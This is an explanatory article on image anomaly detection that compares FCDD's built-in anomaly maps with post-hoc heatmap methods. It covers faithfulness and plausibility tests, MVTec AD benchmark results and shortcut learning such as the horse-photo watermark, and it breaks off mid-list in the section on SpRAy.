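# Anomaly detectors with built-in localization versus post-hoc heatmaps

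## What an anomaly heatmap is and how it can be tested

Image anomaly detection means finding pictures that differ from the normal ones of their kind, such as a photograph of a cracked bottle among photographs of intact ones. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as a data point whose probability density under the distribution of normal data is at or below a small threshold. Nobody knows the true distribution of bottle photographs, so a detector has to learn a stand-in for it from examples.

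A bottle factory has many photographs of good bottles but few of broken ones, and its engineers cannot list in advance every way a bottle can break. They therefore train the detector only on nominal images, which are images without the anomalies it should detect. For each new photograph, the detector returns an anomaly score, a single number that is higher for more unusual images. Suppose that good bottles mostly score between 1 and 3 and a cracked one scores 7. If the factory sets the threshold at 4, it rejects the cracked bottle. A lower threshold would catch fainter cracks but also reject more good bottles. Ruff and colleagues warn that the normal data can change, for instance when the lighting does, and that a detector trained on the earlier data may then flag normal objects as anomalous.

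An anomaly map is a grid of numbers laid over an image, with higher numbers where the image is more anomalous. People usually view it as a coloured heatmap. It shows an operator where something looks wrong, which a single anomaly score doesn't. Some detectors compute this map as a step towards the score. Others give only the score, and an engineer derives a heatmap from the finished model afterwards. The two kinds of map can differ in how accurately they reflect the way the detector scores the image, and in whether they reveal when it is reacting to the wrong thing.

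### From pixels to a grid of features

Many image detectors are convolutional neural networks, or start from one. A convolutional layer slides a small filter, often 3 pixels by 3, across the image and produces a grid of numbers, each of which depends only on the pixels under the filter at one position. The region of the input image that can influence a cell of a layer's grid is the cell's receptive field. With 3-by-3 filters, the receptive field is 5 pixels wide after a second layer and 7 after a third. Pooling layers, which shrink the grid by merging neighbouring cells, make it grow faster.

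The grid still preserves the spatial layout of the image. As Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020) explain in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, the lower-left cell has its receptive field in the lower-left corner of the image, and the other cells follow the same pattern. A pixel's influence on a cell fades with its distance from the centre of the cell's receptive field, roughly along a bell curve.

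Each layer has many filters, so each cell holds a list of numbers, called a patch feature. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels might shrink to a grid of 28 by 28 cells, with a few hundred numbers in each. If a detector measures how far each patch feature lies from what it learned on nominal images, the resulting grid of distances is already an anomaly map. If the network instead ends in fully connected layers, where every output depends on every input, the grid becomes one long vector, and location can no longer be read from it.

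### Built-in maps and post-hoc attribution

A built-in map is an anomaly map that the detector computes as part of its own scoring. The simplest case is the autoencoder, a network that squeezes an image through a narrow bottleneck and rebuilds it. Engineers train it to rebuild nominal images well. A crack is unlike anything in the training data, so the rebuilt glass usually comes out wrong there, although some autoencoders reproduce anomalies well. The map is the squared difference between the original and the copy at each pixel, and its average can serve as the score.

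Post-hoc attribution works in the opposite direction, starting from a finished model's score and dividing it among the input pixels. The detector in *Multi-Cue Anomaly Detection and Localization under Data Contamination* (2026) needs post-hoc attribution because its image score combines several signals, including measures of deviation and uncertainty, and does not show where the anomaly is. To locate the anomaly, the method computes gradients of each signal, averages the resulting maps and smooths them.

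Three attribution methods come up again and again:

- **Plain gradients.** The gradient of the score with respect to a pixel measures how much the score would move if that pixel changed slightly. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, give the rationale: if a small change in an input causes a big change in the output, that input is important. But sensitivity is a different thing from a share of the score. Where the score has levelled off, a crack can account for all of it and still have a gradient near zero.
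- **Grad-CAM.** This method stops at a late convolutional layer instead of going back to the pixels. It weights each filter's grid by the average gradient of the score with respect to that grid, adds the weighted grids up and keeps the positive part. The map is therefore as coarse as the layer's grid, and enlarging it to the size of the photograph adds no detail.
- **Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).** LRP starts with the score itself and passes it backwards through the model, layer by layer, giving each unit a portion according to what it contributed. The total stays roughly constant on the way down, so the pixel values add up to about the score. The sharing rule depends on the type of layer, and anomaly scores built from distances need rules of their own.

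### Can the score be computed from the map?

An autoencoder's anomaly score can be recovered from its heatmap by averaging the map. For other detectors, the score is the sum of the cells or the largest one. No simple operation on a plain gradient map returns the score, so that kind of map fails the test.

A similar complaint is made about attention, the weights some networks use to combine parts of their input, which many people read as an explanation. *Interpretable by Design* (2022) notes that these weights are not necessarily a sufficient statistic for the prediction, meaning that someone with only the weights could not always work out what the model predicted.

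However, a useless map can pass this test. If the bottle's score of 7 is spread evenly over every pixel, the map adds up to exactly 7 but doesn't show where the anomaly is. An LRP map also adds up to about the right total, but the share it gives each pixel could still be wrong. A built-in map differs because it is computed first and the score is computed only from it, so the score can't change unless the map changes.

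### Does changing the marked pixels change the score?

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. A faithful heatmap marks the pixels that drive the anomaly score. The usual test is perturbation, which means erasing the pixels that the map ranks highest and checking whether the score changes. One can also erase the lowest-ranked pixels, which should leave the score unchanged.

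The procedure needs a comparison, because erasing almost anything may move the score a little. *endoExplain* (2026), a protocol for auditing classifiers of colonoscopy images, replaces the top 20% of pixels with a fixed average colour, then does the same to randomly chosen pixels of equal area, 20 times per image. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026), which studies a classifier of forged review photographs, uses a stricter test. It accepts a map only if deleting its highlights moves the score more than deleting those of the best trivial map. The trivial maps are random noise, a blob in the centre and an outline of the image's edges, all drawn without running the classifier.

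A known weakness of erasure, which *endoExplain* acknowledges, is that a blanked patch can have borders unlike anything in the training data. This is a minor problem for a classifier, but it nearly invalidates the test for an anomaly detector, which responds to unfamiliar input. Covering a crack with a grey square may well raise the anomaly score.

Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection*, have a neat way round this. They work with sound, specifically recordings of an industrial wood planer turned into spectrograms (pictures of pitch against time), but the method carries over to photographs. They replace the marked region with the autoencoder's own reconstruction of it, which approximates what a normal recording would have there. Then they run the model again and compute

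faithfulness = max(1 − error after replacement / error before, 0).

If the error falls from 0.08 to 0.02, the map scores 0.75. If the error does not fall, the map scores 0. They also had 46 anomalous recordings annotated by ear and by eye, and separately measured how well each map's peaks fell inside the annotated intervals. The two rankings differed. For a variant of the autoencoder trained on partly masked input, a gradient map agreed best with the annotations, while the model's own error map was the most faithful at the higher cut-offs. Grad-CAM was the worst overall. The error map's success calls for some caution, because the map marks the places where input and reconstruction differ most and the test then swaps in the reconstruction at those same places, so the map was almost bound to score well.

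All erasure tests assume that different parts of the input contribute independently, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg spell out without endorsing. Suppose a bottle has two cracks that each reach 7 in a detector's map, and the detector's score is the largest value in the map. Repairing either crack alone leaves the score at 7, even though the map marks both as anomalous. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies the model and a persistent critic can always find an input where the explanation doesn't match the model's behavior.

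### Does the map match the annotator's mask?

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. In practice, an anomaly map is plausible if it agrees with a mask, an outline of the defect that a human annotator draws pixel by pixel. Such masks became widely available with a dataset from the German machine-vision company MVTec, which Bergmann, Fauser and colleagues (2019) describe in *MVTec AD*.

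MVTec AD has 15 categories: ten objects, such as bottles, cables, screws and zippers, and five textures, such as carpet and leather. The 3,629 training images are all free of defects. Of the 1,725 test images, 467 are defect-free and 1,258 show defects. There are 73 types of defect, and masks mark 1,888 defective regions. The bottle category, for example, has 209 training images, 20 defect-free test images and 63 defective ones. MVTec's staff made the defects by hand to resemble those found in real factories. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) still calls this the standard benchmark for industrial anomaly detection. It follows the usual practice of training and scoring a detector on each category separately, then averaging the 15 results.

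The usual measure of agreement is pixel AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve computed over pixels. The curve plots the share of defect pixels above a cut-off against the share of normal pixels above it, as the cut-off is lowered through all the values in the map. The area under the curve equals the chance that a random defect pixel has a higher map value than a random normal pixel. A perfect map scores 1.0 and a random one 0.5.

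A map with a high pixel AUROC can still produce many false positives. A bottle image in MVTec AD measures 900 by 900 pixels, or 810,000 in total. Suppose a crack covers 1% of the image, and every crack pixel scores higher than 95% of the normal pixels. The pixel AUROC is then at least 0.95, but a threshold low enough to catch the whole crack may also flag about 40,000 normal pixels, five for every crack pixel.

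Bergmann and colleagues had a related problem turning maps into yes-or-no outlines. They set aside some defect-free images and raised the cut-off until the largest falsely flagged region on them was just smaller than a minimum defect size. One autoencoder's maps of the bottles had a pixel AUROC of 0.93, but at that cut-off their per-region overlap with the masks was only 0.15. On hazelnuts the figures were 0.97 and 0.00. The researchers attribute the low overlap to the cut-off, which is hard to set without seeing any defects. Partly for this reason, overlap is often reported over a range of cut-offs. *Transfer Learning Gaussian Anomaly Detection by Fine-tuning Representations* (2021) uses overlap alongside pixel AUROC because it gives more weight to small, local defects.

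All of these numbers compare a map with a mask. The detector's score appears nowhere in the calculation.

### A reflection on the glass

Suppose now that the good bottles, in training and in testing, come from one camera station and the cracked bottles from another, where a lamp throws a bright reflection on the shoulder of the glass. The detector has never met that reflection, and gives every cracked bottle a 7 because of it. It ignores the cracks. On this test set it makes no mistakes at all. That is a shortcut, or Clever Hans effect: a feature that yields right answers on the test data for a reason unrelated to the task. (Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do sums and was in fact reading its master; Liznerski and colleagues found a detector that responded to a watermark on horse photographs.)

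Take two maps of one such bottle, with a crack that covers 1% of the image and a reflection that covers 2%.

| Map | Score after restoring the marked area to normal glass | Pixel AUROC against the crack mask |
|---|---|---|
| Marks only the reflection | falls from 7 to 2 | 0.49 |
| Marks only the crack | stays at 7 | 1.0 |

The map of the reflection is faithful to the detector's score but implausible, because it doesn't mark the defect. Its pixel AUROC is just under 0.5, about chance level, because nearly all its pixels tie at zero. The map of the crack matches the annotator's outline perfectly but does not show what produced the score. Choosing between the maps by pixel AUROC would therefore favor the crack map and miss the detector's reliance on the reflection.

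Jacovi and Goldberg object on these grounds to any test of faithfulness that relies on human labels. An explanation has to work for a model's mistakes as well as its successes, but a label records what the model should have done. In a real example from Kuturin and colleagues, a blob in the centre of the picture, which had no link to the model, matched the masks of edited regions as well as the best of the maps they tested.

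MVTec AD is a poor test of whether a detector responds to lamps and reflections, because its photographs were taken under highly controlled lighting that was varied on purpose only for some objects. A detector with this weakness could still do well on the benchmark.

### The case for models that explain themselves

The obvious remedy for these attribution failures is to use models that need no attribution. Rudin (2018) makes the best-known argument for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. An explanation that matched a black-box model everywhere would equal the model and make it unnecessary, so a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the user cannot tell when. Even full agreement on outputs would not show that the explanation reflects how the model works, since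 two models can reach the same answers from different features.

Rudin's alternative for images is a network that finds parts of a new picture resembling prototypes, which are parts of training pictures, and bases its prediction on a weighted sum of the similarities. For example, it classifies a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the bird's head and throat resemble a prototype head and throat. The similarities that explain the prediction are also used to compute it, and the same is true of an anomaly map from which a detector takes its score.

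The argument about agreement applies only loosely to heatmaps, because a gradient map is not meant to reproduce the model's outputs. Rudin's criticism of saliency maps (heatmaps of which pixels matter to a prediction) is more relevant. Such maps tend to highlight edges whatever the model is doing, and she shows a photograph of a dog whose maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" are nearly the same. A crack in a bottle is an edge, so a method that highlights edges would mark it even if the detector responded only to the lamp.

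Rudin concedes, however, that a black box with an explanation would have revealed one shortcut, as would an interpretable model. A neural network for chest X-rays had picked up on the word "portable" printed in the image, which reflects the equipment used and not the patient's condition.

In reply to Rudin, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that has to pass the same tests as any post-hoc method. Madsen and colleagues explain that the claim can fail because designers often constrain only one part of a model and leave the rest a black box. They use attention as an example. The attention step is a weighted sum that anyone can read, but it weights the outputs of an earlier network that may already have mixed the words of a sentence together. A large weight at the fifth position therefore need not mean that the fifth word mattered.

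Anomaly detectors with built-in maps have the same structure. The last step, from map to score, can be inspected, but the steps from pixels to map run through a deep network. Each cell's value depends on a receptive field that can be much wider than the area the cell covers in the heatmap. Rudin's objection that saliency maps show which part of an image a network uses, but not how the network uses it, also applies to built-in maps. A cell over the crack can have a high value because of the crack's edge, its colour or a glint of the lamp thirty pixels away, and the heatmap looks the same in all three cases.

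## Fully convolutional data description (FCDD), whose map adds up to the score

Fully convolutional data description (FCDD) is an anomaly detector that Liznerski and colleagues introduced in 2020. Its network computes an anomaly map, and the anomaly score is the sum of the map's cells. Most of its mathematics comes from two earlier detectors that produce a score without a map.

### Deep SVDD: distance from a fixed point

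The older of the two is Deep support vector data description, or Deep SVDD, which Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Deep One-Class Classification*. A network φ turns each image x into a vector, and training pulls the vectors of nominal images towards a fixed point c, the centre. Training minimizes

average of ‖φ(x) − c‖² over the training images + a penalty on large weights.

The anomaly score of a new image is its squared distance from the centre, ‖φ(x) − c‖². To map hundreds of different bottles to nearly the same point, the network has to keep the features they share and drop those that vary. A cracked bottle lacks some of the shared features, so it should land farther from the centre. Training doesn't guarantee this, because the training data contains no cracked bottles.

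The method can fail through hypersphere collapse. If training could also adjust c, the best solution would be to set every weight to zero. Every image would then produce the same output, c would equal that output, and all distances would be zero, even for cracked bottles. Ruff and colleagues therefore fix c before training, at the average output of the untrained network on some of the data. They also have to remove the bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its output, because a layer with a bias can produce c for every image.

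*Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists collapse as the first of three weaknesses. The other two are that the centre is chosen by a rule of thumb, so it may not be the best one, and that the model is a black box.

### Adding outliers

One remedy for collapse is to add an auxiliary set of outliers to training, which the network should map far from the centre. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) call this outlier exposure in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, and they find that it helps the detector recognize kinds of anomalies that the set doesn't contain. Outliers for photographs are easy to find, since almost any random picture from the internet will do. According to *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024), the approach consistently beats purely unsupervised detectors on image benchmarks.

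Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2020) built the hypersphere classifier around this idea in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*. An ordinary two-class classifier divides the space of network outputs with a flat boundary, so the nominal side stretches off to infinity. The hypersphere classifier instead gives an output z the probability exp(−h(z)) of being nominal. This equals 1 at the centre and falls with distance in every direction, which makes the nominal region a ball. Taking the centre as zero, the distance function is

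h(z) = sqrt(‖z‖² + 1) − 1,

known as the pseudo-Huber loss. It grows like the squared distance near the centre and like the plain distance farther out, so a few far-off images can't dominate training. The loss for each image is then

- h(z) if the image is nominal,
- −log(1 − exp(−h(z))) if it is an outlier.

Collapse no longer minimizes the loss, because an outlier mapped to the centre has h = 0 and an infinite loss. An outlier's loss falls to 0.46 at h = 1 and 0.05 at h = 3. If there are no outliers and h is the plain squared distance, the formula reduces to Deep SVDD with its centre at zero.

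The usual test takes a classification dataset, such as the ten classes of small photographs in CIFAR-10, and treats one class as nominal and the rest as anomalous. Detection AUC is the chance that a random anomalous image gets a higher score than a random nominal one. Deep SVDD reached 0.65 on CIFAR-10, and the hypersphere classifier reached 0.96. Much of that gap comes from the outliers, and few of them are needed. On ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, an ordinary classifier trained with 64 random outliers beat all the earlier methods. A network trained to tell cars from beavers was good at detecting things that aren't cars, even though the test contained no beavers.

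Ruff and colleagues suspected that 64 pictures were enough because each natural photograph contains many informative features, from fine texture to overall shape. Performance dropped quickly when they blurred the outliers slightly, which supports the idea. This matters for reading heatmaps, because a detector trained this way scores images by whatever separates the nominal ones from its particular set of outliers. If those outliers happen to differ in fine texture, the detector may measure fine texture, even if the user wanted to detect something else.

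### From one distance to a grid of distances

The hypersphere classifiers in these experiments end in fully connected layers, which mix all locations together. Liznerski and colleagues removed those layers. FCDD has only convolutional and pooling layers, and its last layer has a single filter, so the output is a grid with one number φ(X) per cell for an image X. The anomaly map applies the pseudo-Huber formula to each cell separately:

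A(X) = sqrt(φ(X)² + 1) − 1.

An output of 0 gives a map value of 0, outputs of 1 and −1 give 0.41, and outputs of 3 and −3 give 2.16. The formula no longer includes the centre c because the last layer's bias term replaces it. FCDD can use a bias term because it trains with anomalies.

FCDD uses the training objective of the hypersphere classifier but replaces the distance with the average of the map. If a is the average of all cells in A(X), the loss is a for a nominal image and −log(1 − exp(−a)) for an anomalous one, so training pushes the map down on nominal images and up on anomalous ones. The anomaly score is the sum of the cells. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the grid has 28 by 28 cells, so the sum is 784 times the average, and sorting images by either gives the same order.

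A grid of 2 by 2 cells is enough to show how this works. Take two images with these outputs:

| Image | Network outputs φ | Map A | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strong cell | 2.83, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Four weak cells | 1.12, 1.12, 1.12, 1.12 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 |

Any threshold on the score gives both images the same result, but their maps differ. In the first image, the whole score comes from one corner, as it might with a crack. In the second, it comes equally from everywhere, as it might if the light were too dim. An operator would want to know which has happened but couldn't tell from the score alone.

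Given the same four outputs as one vector, the hypersphere classifier's formula returns 2 for the first image and 1.45 for the second. The 1.45 doesn't split neatly into four contributions, because one square root covers all four outputs. FCDD takes the square root within each cell and then adds the cell values, so each value is an exact share of the score.

Both maps in the example average 0.5, so both images have the same training loss, which is 0.5 if they are labelled nominal and 0.93 if they are labelled anomalous. The objective therefore doesn't reward the network for putting a high value in the right cell. The map localizes defects only because a cell cannot react to anything outside its receptive field.

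Because the score is the sum of all the cells, many faint cells can also contribute more to it than a few bright ones. Suppose a bottle's map has four bright cells at 1.5 over a crack, and the other 780 cells are at 0.01. The crack contributes 6 to the score and the faint background contributes 7.8. An operator seeing the bright spot would reasonably conclude that the crack accounts for the score, when more than half of it comes from cells that look blank.

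Later variants of FCDD also sum the map to get the score. *Explainable Deep Anomaly Detection with Sequential Hypothesis Testing for Robotic Sewer Inspection* (2025) uses this sum to score images of sewers, with a threshold tuned on separate calibration images. *Explainable Deep Convolutional Multi-Type Anomaly Detection* (2025) gives each type of anomaly its own map, and each map adds up to its own score. Unlike a single map, these maps give some information about the kind of anomaly the network has found.

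### Confetti in place of defects

Random photographs make good outliers when the anomalies are whole objects of the wrong class, but they help little on MVTec AD, where the anomalies are defects in objects of the right class, such as a crack in a bottle. Liznerski and colleagues instead made synthetic defects by adding coloured blobs, which they call confetti noise, to nominal images. During training, each nominal image has a 50% chance of being replaced by an anomalous one. The first ten layers of the network come from VGG11, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, and stay frozen. Training changes only the convolutional layers after them.

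Liznerski and colleagues also tested a semi-supervised version, which trains on one real defect of each type along with its mask, or at most eight images per category. The masks let the loss work on individual pixels, so it lowers the map's values where the annotator marked normal material and raises them where the annotator marked a defect. Unlike the training described so far, this rewards high values in the right place.

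### Results in 2020

These were the detection AUCs when the paper appeared:

| Dataset | Autoencoder | Deep SVDD | Hypersphere classifier | FCDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) | 0.82 | 0.93 | not reported | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| ImageNet (30 classes) | 0.56 | not reported | 0.97 | 0.94 |

In the last two columns, FCDD scores one point below the hypersphere classifier on CIFAR-10 and three points below it on ImageNet. These gaps don't isolate the effect of the built-in map, because the detectors differed in other ways too. On CIFAR-10, the hypersphere classifier used outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, while FCDD used outliers from CIFAR-100, a related dataset. On ImageNet, the two detectors used different network designs. Either difference could produce gaps of this size or hide larger ones.

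An experiment in the paper's appendix gives a better estimate. Liznerski and colleagues trained eight versions of FCDD on CIFAR-10 and varied only the size of the first filter, so that the receptive field grew from 18 pixels to 32, the full width of the picture. Detection AUC fell from 0.933 to 0.924, which suggests that restricting each cell to part of the picture does little harm to detection on small photographs. This test isn't perfect either, because larger filters can be harder to train.

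On Fashion-MNIST, FCDD did worse than Deep SVDD, even though FCDD used outliers and Deep SVDD did not.

Liznerski and colleagues measured localization on MVTec AD by pixel AUROC, which they call pixel-wise AUC. FCDD averaged 0.92 over the 15 categories when trained with confetti alone, and 0.96 with the few annotated defects. The best of the eight earlier methods in their comparison averaged 0.89. FCDD's weakest category with confetti alone was pills, at 0.81, and the annotated defects raised that to 0.97. Several later detectors score higher on this benchmark.

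### Inside the receptive field

Each cell of FCDD's map adds exactly its own value to the score, but it is less certain which pixels caused that value. On MVTec AD, each cell has a receptive field of 62 by 62 pixels but represents a square of only 8 by 8 pixels in the finished heatmap. The cause may lie anywhere in the larger window. These windows overlap heavily, and a pixel near the middle of the image can influence about 60 cells, so one small scratch can produce high values across a much larger patch of the heatmap.

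Liznerski and colleagues measured the effect with six networks for MVTec AD, identical except for the size of their filters:

| Receptive field (pixels) | 53 | 91 | 129 | 167 | 205 | 243 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel AUROC | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The score was the exact sum of the map in all six. But at 243 pixels the receptive field is larger than the picture, and a cell in the middle can respond to a crack in any corner, so the map is a much poorer guide to where the defect is. A map that adds up to the score therefore helps locate a defect only when the receptive fields are small.

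The widest network still reached 0.75, well above chance, probably because a pixel's influence fades towards the edge of a receptive field.

### Enlarging the map

People usually want a heatmap as large as the photograph, so FCDD has to turn 784 cells into 50,176 pixels. Liznerski and colleagues use a fixed rule for this, because a network would need masks to learn it, and a factory that has only good bottles has no masks. For each cell, they find the pixel at the centre of its receptive field, place a two-dimensional bell curve there, and multiply the curve by the cell's value. The enlarged map is the sum of these curves. Each curve adds up to about 1 before it is multiplied, so the map's total stays close to the score, apart from the parts of curves that fall outside the picture.

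The rule applies the same bell curve whatever is in the photograph. The curve is a reasonable guess about how influence spreads on average, but it can misplace a particular defect. If a single cell reacts to a crack that lies 20 pixels to the left of its centre, the heatmap peaks 20 pixels to the right of the crack. Neighbouring cells usually react too and correct some of this error.

The width of the curves is a choice, and the paper's appendix gives the pixel AUROC on MVTec AD for seven widths (standard deviations, in pixels). It rises from 0.857 at a width of 4 to 0.922 at 14, then falls to 0.921 at 16. The main results use 12, which isn't quite the best setting.

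This appendix experiment varies only the width of the blur, which leaves the network, the 784-cell map and every image's score unchanged. Pixel AUROC, which measures agreement with the annotators, still rises by more than six points, about twice FCDD's lead over the best earlier method. Pixel AUROC can therefore rise a good deal without any change in what drives the score, and some of FCDD's lead may reflect a good choice of blur. *Explainable Deep Convolutional Multi-Type Anomaly Detection* instead enlarges its maps by bilinear interpolation, which blends the values of neighbouring cells.

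### Colouring the map

Liznerski and colleagues rescale the map before colouring the heatmaps in their paper. They subtract the smallest value, divide by a high percentile of the values, and cap the result at 1. For MVTec AD they use the 97th percentile, so the top 3% of pixels all get the strongest colour, however much their values differ. For CIFAR-10 they use the 85th, so the top 15% all get it.

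For both datasets, they scale each image by its own values alone. This shows the most anomalous part of one image well but makes it hard to compare two. Even in a flawless bottle with a score near zero, the top 3% of pixels turn as red as a crack. Subtracting the minimum also hides any anomaly spread evenly across the image, such as a glow from bad lighting. In the 2 by 2 example, the image with 0.5 in every cell would become all zeros, so none of its score of 2 would be visible.

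For the ImageNet pictures, the researchers scale the heatmaps by the whole test set, which makes the colours comparable between images. But when they used one scale for all the categories of MVTec AD, the toothbrush heatmaps came out as one large red blob, although the underlying values did tend to mark the right places. The paper lists the settings for each figure, and the researchers say they chose them to bring out different properties of the maps. A reader cannot recover the shares of the score from the coloured picture alone.

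### Centred blobs

Liznerski and colleagues thought FCDD's maps explained a detector better than post-hoc attribution would have. They compared the maps with gradient heatmaps on CIFAR-10 and other datasets, and found that the gradient heatmaps were mostly "centered blobs" without spatial context, and so not useful as explanations. FCDD's maps highlighted the bird, ship or truck in a picture, and did so more clearly when training included more outliers.

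The gradient maps explain a hypersphere classifier with fully connected layers, while the built-in maps explain FCDD, a different network. The comparison therefore can't show whether the centred blobs in the gradient maps are an artefact of the gradient method or reflect what the classifier responds to. The main object in a CIFAR-10 picture usually sits near the middle. If the classifier responds mostly to that region, a centred blob is a faithful map of it, and a crisp outline of a bird would be wrong. Computing gradient maps for FCDD itself would have helped, since its built-in map gives each cell's exact share of the score and would have served as a reference.

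No one erased the marked pixels to check whether the score changed, either. The only quantitative test of the maps is pixel AUROC against the annotators' masks on MVTec AD, which measures plausibility. That test leaves out the gradient maps, so the case against them rests on how they look. Kuturin and colleagues' work on forged photographs has already shown that a good match with human expectations proves little.

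The maps allowed sensible guesses about what FCDD had learned. For a detector trained on acorns, green and brown areas tended to look nominal, while a red barn and white snow looked anomalous. Colour clearly mattered, but it wasn't the only factor, because a green caterpillar also stood out. For trousers, the map marked horizontal shapes. In both cases, someone had to compare many maps to find the common factor. On photographs of horses, the maps also showed that FCDD responded to a watermark that earlier researchers had already discovered.

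Later work also relies on plausibility. *An Improved Anomaly Detection Model for Automated Inspection of Power Line Insulators* (2023) applied FCDD to two sets of photographs. The maps of faulty insulators matched the annotations closely on one set and somewhat less well on the other, where the detector was also less accurate. Avoiding all spurious predictions remained an open problem.

### The 2022 reproduction

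In *[Reproducibility Report] Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, Bertoldo and Decencière (2022) reran most of the experiments with the original code. They covered Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and both versions of the MVTec AD test, but couldn't complete ImageNet with the hardware they had. The reproduction was very clean by machine learning standards, as no category differed from the published AUC by more than 2 percentage points and the average difference was below 1.

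They were less convinced that FCDD had set a new state of the art on MVTec AD. That claim rests on an average over 15 categories, which a few very bad results can lower sharply. P-Net, a competing method, had the best result of any unsupervised method on five categories, including a perfect 1.00 on screws, while FCDD was alone in first place on three. But P-Net scored only 0.57 on carpet and 0.70 on cables, which pulled its average down to 0.89. FCDD had a higher average because its results were more consistent across categories.

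Bertoldo and Decencière argue that each category is really a separate dataset, and that someone choosing a detector for a new product wants to know which method usually performs best. They ranked the methods within each category and compared every pair with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether one method beats another so consistently that luck is an unlikely explanation. A method that reconstructs images with a variational autoencoder had a better average rank than unsupervised FCDD, which makes the lead of three points look less impressive. Many of the differences between methods weren't statistically significant, though with only 15 categories the test can miss real differences. A factory that fears a total failure on its product might still prefer the average score, because ranks don't show how badly a method fails.

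They also found a flaw in the way FCDD uses confetti. The label "anomalous" applies to the whole synthetic image, so the loss pushes up every cell in that image's map, including the many that contain only clean material. As a result, the loss can push the cell for the same clean patch of a pill down in a nominal image and up in a confetti image.

The formula gives a rough sense of the harm. With equal numbers of nominal and confetti images, the downward push on a clean cell has strength 1 and the upward push 1/(exp(a) − 1), where a is the average of the confetti image's map. At a = 0.1 the upward push is nearly ten times stronger. The two balance at a = 0.69, and by a = 3 the upward push is almost gone. So the loss can drive clean cells up early in training, but it stops once the cells that contain confetti are high enough to raise the average by themselves. That would explain why FCDD works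 despite the flaw. Bertoldo and Decencière think that fixing it could bring the confetti version closer to the one trained with real masks, which labels each pixel separately. In their runs, the version with masks was clearly better on 11 of the 15 categories.

Another weakness of confetti is that some blobs land on the background, where no real defect would be. This may partly explain what Bertoldo and Decencière saw when they tracked pixel AUROC on the test images during training for seven of the categories. On hazelnuts, it was often at or near its peak after only a few passes through the data, so the layers already trained on ImageNet probably account for much of the performance. In some of the carpet runs, it peaked early and then declined. A factory couldn't simply stop training at the peak, because finding it requires masks of real defects.

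## The watermark on the horse photographs

Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) had already found the watermark that FCDD's maps highlighted on photographs of horses. They found it with LRP while comparing two image classifiers in *Analyzing Classifiers*. The photographs belong to PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 images in which a classifier has to recognize 20 kinds of object. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) later found similar watermarks at the bottom or in the lower left corner of about a fifth of the horse images, as they report in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. The watermarked images all came from one horse-themed website, and people had used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing the watermarks.

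### Two ways to recognize a horse

One of the two classifiers was a deep neural network pretrained on ImageNet. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that describes many small patches of the image by their edges, compares each patch with 256 typical patterns learned from the training images, and averages the differences into a long vector. The method does this for the whole picture and for seven smaller areas, and a linear classifier then computes a score for "horse" from the results. The classifier can therefore learn that a pattern matters only near the bottom of the picture.

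The Fisher vector classifier and the network did about equally well on horses, with average precision of 80.45% and 81.60%. Average precision is high when a classifier ranks the images that contain a horse above the rest. Over all 20 classes, the network was far ahead, at 72.12% against 59.99%. LRP maps showed why horses were an exception. The network's relevance lay on the horse and rider, while most of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance lay on the watermark in the lower left corner.

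To get a map for the Fisher vector classifier, LRP first splits the score among the entries of the vector, which is easy because the score is a weighted sum. It then divides each entry's share among the patches, in proportion to what each patch added to the entry, and spreads each patch's share evenly over its pixels. The division among patches can go wrong because some patches add negative amounts. Suppose an entry's share is 1, and two patches added 5 and −4.9 to the entry. These sum to 0.1, so one patch gets 5/0.1 = 50 and the other −49. Bach and colleagues add a constant of 100 to the divisor, which shrinks these values to about 0.050 and −0.049.

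The two values now add up to 0.001 instead of 1, so the finished map no longer adds up to the score. The researchers kept this version because it did best in a perturbation test that replaced parts of the image with random patches. A map can therefore rank the parts of an image well even if it doesn't add up to the score.

### Cutting the watermark out and pasting it in

Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the watermark out of a horse photograph that the Fisher vector classifier had recognized, and the classifier then failed to recognize the horse. The relevance in the corner of its heatmap vanished, and the rest of the map stayed the same. The same edit hardly changed the neural network's prediction or heatmap. The researchers also pasted the watermark onto a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, and the Fisher vector classifier labelled the car a horse.

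These edits show that the watermark could determine the outcome for particular images. The average heatmap over a sample of horse photographs also had high values in the lower left corner, so the model relied on the watermark in more than a few unusual cases.

The researchers think that pretraining protected the network. ImageNet has classes for zebras and for sorrels, which are reddish-brown horses, so the network already had filters that responded to these animals. The Fisher vector classifier had only the small PASCAL VOC training set to learn from.

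### Grouping heatmaps to find shortcuts

Looking through heatmaps one at a time is slow. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts the maps into groups so that a person needs to look at only a few from each. It has four main steps:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of a class.
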